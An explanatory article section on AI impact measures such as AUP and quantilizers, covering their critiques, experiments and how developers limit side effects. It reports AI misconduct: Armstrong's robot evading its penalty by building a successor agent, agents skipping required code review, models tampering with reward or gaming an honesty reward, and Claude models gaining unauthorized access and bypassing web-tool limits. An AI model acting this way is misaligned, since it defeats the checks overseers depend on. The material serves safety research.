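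Demski also feared that a flawed penalty could make things worse than no penalty. A perfect penalty would improve the results of a bad goal and only reduce performance somewhat with a good one, but a slightly wrong penalty could push the agent toward harm. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI system runs a chemical plant, and its designers penalize the mass of waste it releases. One reaction releases ten tonnes of oxygen, and a slightly slower one releases one tonne of poison. Without the penalty, the system would choose the oxygen reaction. A moderate penalty makes it choose the poisonous one, and a heavy enough penalty makes it shut the plant.

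One mild design, the quantilizer, picks at random from a top share of ordinary plans, such as the top 1%. If one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic, the chance of picking a catastrophic one is at most one in ten thousand, even if all of them rank in the top 1%. Demski found quantilizers theoretically nicer than any impact measure. He admitted that a mild optimizer can cause a catastrophe through negligence, where a low-impact agent would try hard to avoid one. For example, if one ordinary plan in a hundred is catastrophic, the upper limit on the risk is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Demski still thought negligence would be easier to solve than the problem of an agent that keeps finding gaps in its penalty.

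Demski did not think either approach would remove the need to work out what people want, though each might let designers get by with a cruder goal. He doubted that anyone could be confident that a design avoids badly violating human preferences while researchers remain so confused about what a preference is.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) has since given his preference some formal support. It models an agent that knows its environment and maximizes an imperfect, outcome-based proxy for its designers' true reward. Under the paper's conditions, nearly any such proxy leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. The danger comes from the agent's capability, since random behavior is safe in this model, as when an untrained humanoid robot falls over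 and lies there.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. This result favors weaker optimization in general without ruling out AUP. The proof assumes that the objective carries no information about the environment beyond what the designers' preferences convey, but an AUP agent calculates its penalty from what it learns about its environment.

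### An agent that builds another agent

Armstrong gives an example of an agent getting around AUP. A robot earns reward for standing on a blue button at the end of a very long corridor. Alcoves along the way contain glowing squares, and stepping on one lets the robot teleport anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary reward is Ω, a large number, for standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. From $k$ steps away from a glowing square, the robot can attain $\Omega\gamma^{k+1}$, where the discount factor γ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Moving one step closer changes this value by $\Omega(\gamma^{k}-\gamma^{k+1})$, so the penalty is high if Ω is large. The robot therefore zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest glowing square, and reaches the blue button without gaining the ability to teleport.

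Armstrong then lets the robot build a second robot from nearby materials. Building adds no penalty because it doesn't change the first robot's distance from a glowing square. The second robot pursues the same goal, but the penalty covers only the first robot's abilities. Once the second robot is ready, the first does nothing forever, which by definition has no penalty. The second robot walks to a glowing square and teleports to the blue button. The first robot prefers this plan whenever walking to the button would take at least three turns longer than building the second robot.

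Raising λ does not help, because the penalty it multiplies is zero. Turner's proposal to loosen the penalty gradually fails for the same reason, since the robot would start building at even the heaviest setting. Armstrong traced the problem to the agent's ability to restrict its own future actions. AUP tracks what the agent itself can still achieve, so an agent that restricts its own actions can keep that number steady while something it built grows powerful.

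Turner called this probably the main open problem in impact measurement. In 2020 he proposed dropping the auxiliary rewards and penalizing gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal $R$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_\varnothing)],\,0\big)}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

$V_R$ is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from a given state. $s_a$ is the state that follows action $a$, and $s_\varnothing$ is the state that follows doing nothing. The denominator is what the agent loses by doing nothing for one step. Turner reasoned that an agent seeks power to serve its own goal, so it has no use for power that doesn't change its ability to achieve that goal. In a small gridworld with an off-switch, the original AUP agent disabled the switch at any λ up to 1. Turner calculated that an agent with the new penalty would disable it only when λ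 was 0.125 or below.

Armstrong found a way around this version too, using a flaw that ofer had noticed first. The agent programs its successor so that a delay makes no difference. If the successor is ready on time, it restrains its maker for one turn before pursuing the goal. If it is ready a turn late, it pursues the goal immediately. Building the successor then has the same value as pausing at every step, so the penalty is again zero. Turner replied that critics had often declared AUP doomed over problems that a better design later solved, and he expected the same to happen here. He granted that none of his other improvements had fixed this problem, which was some evidence that it was harder. Armstrong hoped that AUP could work for a superintelligence but expected that it would not.

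### A penalty on language-model agents

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested a penalty on current AI agents. Two copies of GPT-6 Luna worked as engineers in a shared code repository. Each could edit only its own files and had to send any other change to a reviewer. When the reviewer stopped responding, one agent often skipped review and made the change the other needed, which the researchers call a favor. To test the penalty, they used tasks in which the obvious change broke an absent team's service but a safe alternative existed. For example, the obvious change might be to raise a page-size limit for every service, and the safe alternative to add a separate limit for the one that needed it.

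The agents earned 10 points for each test their own work passed. Under the penalty, they also lost 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed. Over 200 tasks in each condition, harmful favors fell from 68 to 34 and harmless ones rose from 87 to 107, so the share of favors that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of tasks with a favor fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. The penalty reduced usefulness, since the agents that needed help completed 7 percentage points fewer of their tasks. In one case, an agent withheld a favor that had been harmless without the penalty.

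This trade-off is much better than Shah feared, but the designers gave up objectivity to achieve it. They specified the harm themselves by writing the tests that the absent teams' services had to pass. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* similarly requires someone who can recognize harm, because its method adjusts an AUP-like penalty according to the harm observed so far.

The penalty may not have changed the agents' behavior, since agents under the penalty also saw a running record of the damage. When Choudhury and colleagues removed the penalty and gave the agents reports of what had broken, the share of favors that were harmful fell to 25.5%. It fell to 20.7% when the reports identified the exact edit responsible. The agents also did favors more often with these two kinds of report (on 82.5% and 87% of tasks, respectively) than with neither penalty nor reports.

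## Would a working impact measure change how AI development turns out?

Turner's second doubt was that even a full solution might be of little use, and better measures or safer ways of setting λ would not answer it. Even if researchers found a measure that reliably separated catastrophic plans from acceptable ones and still let an agent do useful work, developers would have to adopt it, and it would have to prevent the kind of disaster that is likely to happen.

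### The temptation to drop the penalty

Turner expected competition and social pressure to make developers cut corners, especially on safety measures that require extra resources. An impact penalty takes computing power to calculate, time to build into a system, and extra training time if developers start with a heavy penalty and loosen it slowly. Turner thought impact measures would matter most in a world where people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it. In that world, the first developer to loosen the penalty too far, or to drop it, "ends the game".

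Suppose 20 developers have such systems, and each has a 2% chance per year of making this mistake. If the chances are independent, the probability that nobody makes it is about 67% over one year and under 2% over ten. The penalty gives people more time, and its value depends on how they use it.

An impact penalty rules out profitable plans, which may matter more to developers than the extra computing it requires. In SafeLife, Turner's agent spent 1.1 million of its 5 million training steps preparing the penalty, which a rich developer could afford. Matthew Barnett, who was fairly sympathetic to the research, doubted that a low-impact system could compete with systems that had no penalty. A developer who slightly lowers λ, the penalty's weight, immediately gets a more useful product and may see no harm from it.

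The same argument applies to any safeguard that burdens developers, so it supports regulation or agreements between developers at least as much as it counts against impact measures. Recent evidence on how developers behave is mixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company, which makes the Claude models, was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Speed had weakened a safeguard, and the company then committed considerable resources to restoring it. But its restraint does not bind its competitors, and in Turner's scenario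 a single careless developer is enough.

### An agent unfit for ordinary work

AUP aims only to prevent catastrophes, so an agent that relies on it for safety may still do a lot of lesser damage. Wei Dai concluded that people could not safely give such an agent ordinary goals, such as inventing a better widget or making someone more successful. They would have to reserve it for reducing existential risks, where some damage is worth accepting. Dai added that researchers often don't make clear whether they aim for "safe for general use" or only for this lower standard, which can confuse strategists and policy makers.

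How much this matters depends on how capable the agent is. AUP reduced ordinary side effects in SafeLife, and Turner thought some version would probably do the same in a wide range of real tasks, as long as the agent was less capable than people. For superhuman agents, he proposed penalizing only gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. Breaking a vase usually brings no such gain, so the penalty usually wouldn't discourage it, and Dai's objection holds for the systems that could do the most harm.

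The restriction would also make it harder for a company to compete, because keeping its best system for emergencies would mean giving up most of the income from it. Developers already restrict some systems. Anthropic, for example, gives certain partners access to Claude Mythos 5 without cybersecurity safeguards, while its generally released models have them. But that policy limits who may use a system, not which goals they may give it, and the company can still sell its generally released models to everyone else.

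Even the permitted uses may require large changes, which a low-impact agent is meant to avoid. Reducing the risk of extinction, for example, might mean enforcing a treaty or stopping someone else's dangerous system. Turner included a version of this objection in his own list, saying that people want to reach a stable, good future and it isn't clear how impact measures help them get there. In 2019 he accepted that low-impact systems could not do anything really ambitious for now, though he thought this was irrelevant to his main reasons for studying them.

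### Losing control gradually

In his question, Turner quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who doubted that the typical disaster would be an accident in which an AI had more impact than its designers wanted. Christiano expected the world to change faster and faster as AI grew more powerful, until people understood little of what was happening and had to rely on AI to make progress. They would feel unable to stop and think, because they would not trust others to give them time. This might end in a sudden catastrophe, but Christiano thought it more likely that the world would "drift off the rails" over months or years.

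People in that situation would want AI to help them design and enforce agreements, manage the effects of other AI systems, and improve their institutions. All of this work involves large changes. Christiano asked in what sense the terrible outcomes involve more impact than the intended ones. Suppose one system helps a government write rules that keep officials informed and in charge, and another writes rules that no official understands. Both may change the same number of laws and affect the same number of people.

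Turner's theory of impact gives a partial answer, because in the second case people lose some of their ability to get what they want. But AUP tracks the agent's abilities, and the agent doesn't necessarily gain any when officials lose control. Comparing the agent with inaction can also hide the loss. Suppose a thousand firms each let an agent take over their managers' decisions, and any firm that held back would have lost its business to the others. If any one agent had done nothing, machines would still have ended up making almost all of those decisions. So each agent can stay within a strict limit while people lose control of the whole industry.

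This is a strong argument against relying on impact measures to prevent the disaster Christiano had in mind, but they could still help prevent others. If an agent might seize a power grid, a penalty that stops it is worth having regardless of what happens to the firms.

Christiano granted that low impact is what people need in one situation, where they already know how to build an AI that could quickly remake the world, everyone has chosen not to, and the main worry is that somebody will do it by accident. He thought this coherent enough to plan for but quite unlikely, and without precedent. He said it could still be the best hope for someone very pessimistic about alignment.

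On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Laboratories have not agreed to this, although Anthropic had said in August that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Even an agreement would not create the situation Christiano described, in which people can already transform the world and have all chosen not to, because the proposed limits would rise as safeguards improved. An agreement would do more to answer Turner's worry about competition, because laboratories could no longer get ahead by dropping a safeguard they had to show before going further.

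### Other uses for the idea

Barnett thought some critics were faulting impact measures for failing at jobs that nobody had designed them to do. He described four ways a measure could help:

- An AI that is still learning what people value could have a penalty that shrinks as its evidence grows. It might begin with laundry and dishes and only much later run a company.
- Developers could limit what a system does during training, when its goals may still be wrong, and remove the penalty from the finished product.
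- A penalty could keep a system to a limited job, such as answering questions without rearranging the world to do so.
- Research on impact could clear up confusion about alignment even if nobody ever used a measure.

The competitive argument is strongest against the third use, because the penalty stays on while the system does its job. It is much weaker against the second, because customers would never get the penalized version. Barnett had trouble imagining exactly how to apply a penalty during training, but he was right that systems can be dangerous before anyone releases them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations.

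By 2020 Turner put most weight on the fourth use, which AI safety researchers call deconfusion. It means making a subject possible to think about clearly. His main example was the claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power. Skeptics would say that chimpanzees don't try to take over the world, and believers would say that intelligent animals gather resources and thrive. Turner thought both arguments were confused, because animals don't pursue their goals optimally. His work on impact had led him to the precise question of whether, for most reward functions, the best possible policy leads to states from which an agent could achieve many different goals. He then proved theorems about when it does.

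Barnett had already made the good counterargument that impact is not obviously more urgent to clarify than any other concept. Any research can be said to reduce confusion. Turner could at least point to results, including the surprising finding that preserving the ability to pursue one learned reward made an agent careful in SafeLife. But defending the research as a way to reduce confusion gives up much of the case for the measure, which concedes part of the pessimists' argument.

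Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, also doubted the standard use. He argued that adding a penalty to the training objective does little if the trained system ends up with some other objective. To make the training objective itself safe, the measure would have to capture almost everything people care about, and by then it would add little. He proposed using the mathematics of AUP to check whether an optimizer serves some goals better than others:

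$$\text{neutrality}(f, Y) = \operatorname{stdev}\big\{V_y(f(y)) - V_y(\varnothing) : y \in Y\big\}$$

Here $f$ is the optimizer, $Y$ is a set of goals, and $f(y)$ is the policy the optimizer produces for goal $y$. $V_y$ is how much of that goal a policy can expect to achieve, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. AUP averages the sizes of such changes, but Hubinger measured their spread. If an optimizer improves three goals by 5 points each, the average is 5 and the spread is 0. If it improves them by 1, 5 and 9, the average is still 5 but the spread is about 3.3, and widespread use would shift the world toward the third goal. Hubinger's measure is closer to Christiano's concern than AUP is, since one way the world could drift is toward goals that are easy to specify.

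Commenters objected that some goals, such as building perpetual motion machines, are impossible to advance. An optimizer that adds 6 points to paperclip production and none to perpetual motion has a spread of 3, but that doesn't make it biased. They also noted that a deceptive system might behave neutrally only while being checked. Hubinger replied that he wanted to examine the system's internal algorithm and not just its behavior, but admitted that such deception was still possible. Rohin Shah doubted that anyone could cleanly separate a system's optimizer from its objective, which the check requires.

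### How the proponents changed their minds

Turner finished *Reframing Impact* in 2020 after about 700 hours of work, and in its last post he gave his credence in each of the main claims.

| Claim | Turner's credence |
|---|---|
| A simple closed-form solution to catastrophe avoidance exists | 25% |
| Some version of AUP solves side-effect problems for an extremely wide class of real tasks, if the agent is less capable than people | 65% |
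| For superhuman agents, penalizing gains in the ability to achieve their own goal works better than tracking other goals | 65% |
| Misaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give agents a reason to seek power | 70% |
| Powerful reinforcement learning on arbitrary rewards generally produces agents that try to take over the world | 75% |
| If misaligned goals are dangerous for that reason, having agents pursue goals without gaining power prevents catastrophe | 85% |
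| People feel impact when their ability to get what they want changes | 95% |

Multiplying 70% by 85% gives about 60% confidence that power-seeking is the danger and that avoiding it would work. Turner was much less confident that anyone could turn this idea into a simple formula, and the 25% applied only to writing down a safe objective.

Shah questioned whether the idea was clear even in words. Turner had given the example of a factory manager who must make many paperclips this month but will be fired for increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make people work longer hours, or switch to a steel that caused fewer defects. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions but did not have an answer yet.

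In 2020, Turner also agreed with much of the pessimism about using impact measures. He saw no good explanation of how they would scale to very advanced AI, how to get every developer to cooperate, or how they would help much when a system's learned objective differed from its training objective. He disagreed only with pessimism about whether the research was useful.

In 2022, looking back on his PhD, Turner called AUP "pointless" for aligning advanced AI, though he still thought the SafeLife result was cool. He wished he had stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier, and believed he had stayed with them partly because they were comfortable, well-defined problems. Krakovna replied that impact measures were "not super useful for alignment (apart from deconfusion)" and that she too had moved on. She valued the power-seeking work more than Turner did, and had often used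 his paper on it to explain the danger to machine learning researchers at DeepMind.

These statements are better evidence of the proponents' priorities than of any particular flaw in AUP. Turner said his new understanding of alignment had not given him specific objections to the older methods. He suspected that he had been clinging to them and that he could admit his doubts once he had another reason for hope.

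Turner made a more specific objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward shapes a system during training but doesn't necessarily become its goal. An agent rewarded for eating pizza may learn to pursue pizza but not reward without pizza. Similarly, an agent trained with an impact penalty may learn to avoid something specific, such as green cells, without acquiring a general aim of keeping its impact low. A correct penalty would then not be enough to produce a low-impact agent. In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the argument to a family of training methods called model-free policy gradients. A critic replied that even these methods might produce a system that pursues reward.

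Anthropic's experience supports part of each view. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn reward by cheating. In simulations, the model pursued high scores by attacking other systems and would tamper with its own reward function, so training can produce something close to a reward seeker. But an impact penalty still wouldn't be reliable for such a system, because it would have a reason to cheat on the part of the score that measures impact. During an earlier training run, a Claude model piled on disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty, and Anthropic discarded three days of training. An impact penalty might likewise teach a model merely to look cautious.

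Turner's objection also weakened the defense of his research as deconfusion. In 2024 he wrote that his own papers on power-seeking had treated reward as the agent's goal, and that he sometimes fantasized about retracting one of them.

### How developers limit side effects now

In the same 2024 reflections, Turner called the original examples "quaint". He thought a robot that understands language would be unlikely to take a request to clean the floor so literally that it broke vases to save time, though it might break them by misjudging the effects of its actions. He still hoped AUP might one day help language-model agents learn to check with people before doing something drastic, but he added that asking them to check in might be enough.

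The 2026 incidents suggest that this was a little too optimistic. One of the two main failures Anthropic identified was "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions on the real internet for the narrow goal of solving a cybersecurity test. That is close to the problem impact measures were meant to solve. The evaluators contributed to this failure by wrongly telling the models they had no internet access, so the models may have doubted that the systems they reached were real.

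Anthropic responded mainly by limiting what agents can reach and monitoring what they do. It asks evaluators to run cybersecurity tests in sealed environments with no internet access by default, and to state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed. A classifier checks for attempts to escape from the company's own test environments. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also looks for training environments that reward cheating and fixes them. None of these measures reduces an agent's reward based on how much change it causes.

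Some researchers have looked for substitutes that don't require measuring the state of the world. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) wrote that existing impact measures work only in fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, partly because using them requires observing that state. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of 99 actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow 100. Such a limit is easy to check, but the proposal assumes that developers have already removed any single action that could do serious harm.

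In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) study single actions and cite relative reachability as an earlier approach to the same concern. They label each software tool by its effect. Moving a calendar event counts as a correctable change, but sending an email is destructive because the recipient can't unread it. An agent must get the user's confirmation before any destructive action. Before training, one small model deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times in their test. Training on good examples taught models to be careful with familiar tools, but much of the habit disappeared with new ones, as one might expect from Turner's argument about reward. Extra training to suppress bad actions brought no further improvement.

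Explicit restrictions don't always hold either. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, and getting around restrictions on access to data. In other cases, Claude used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.
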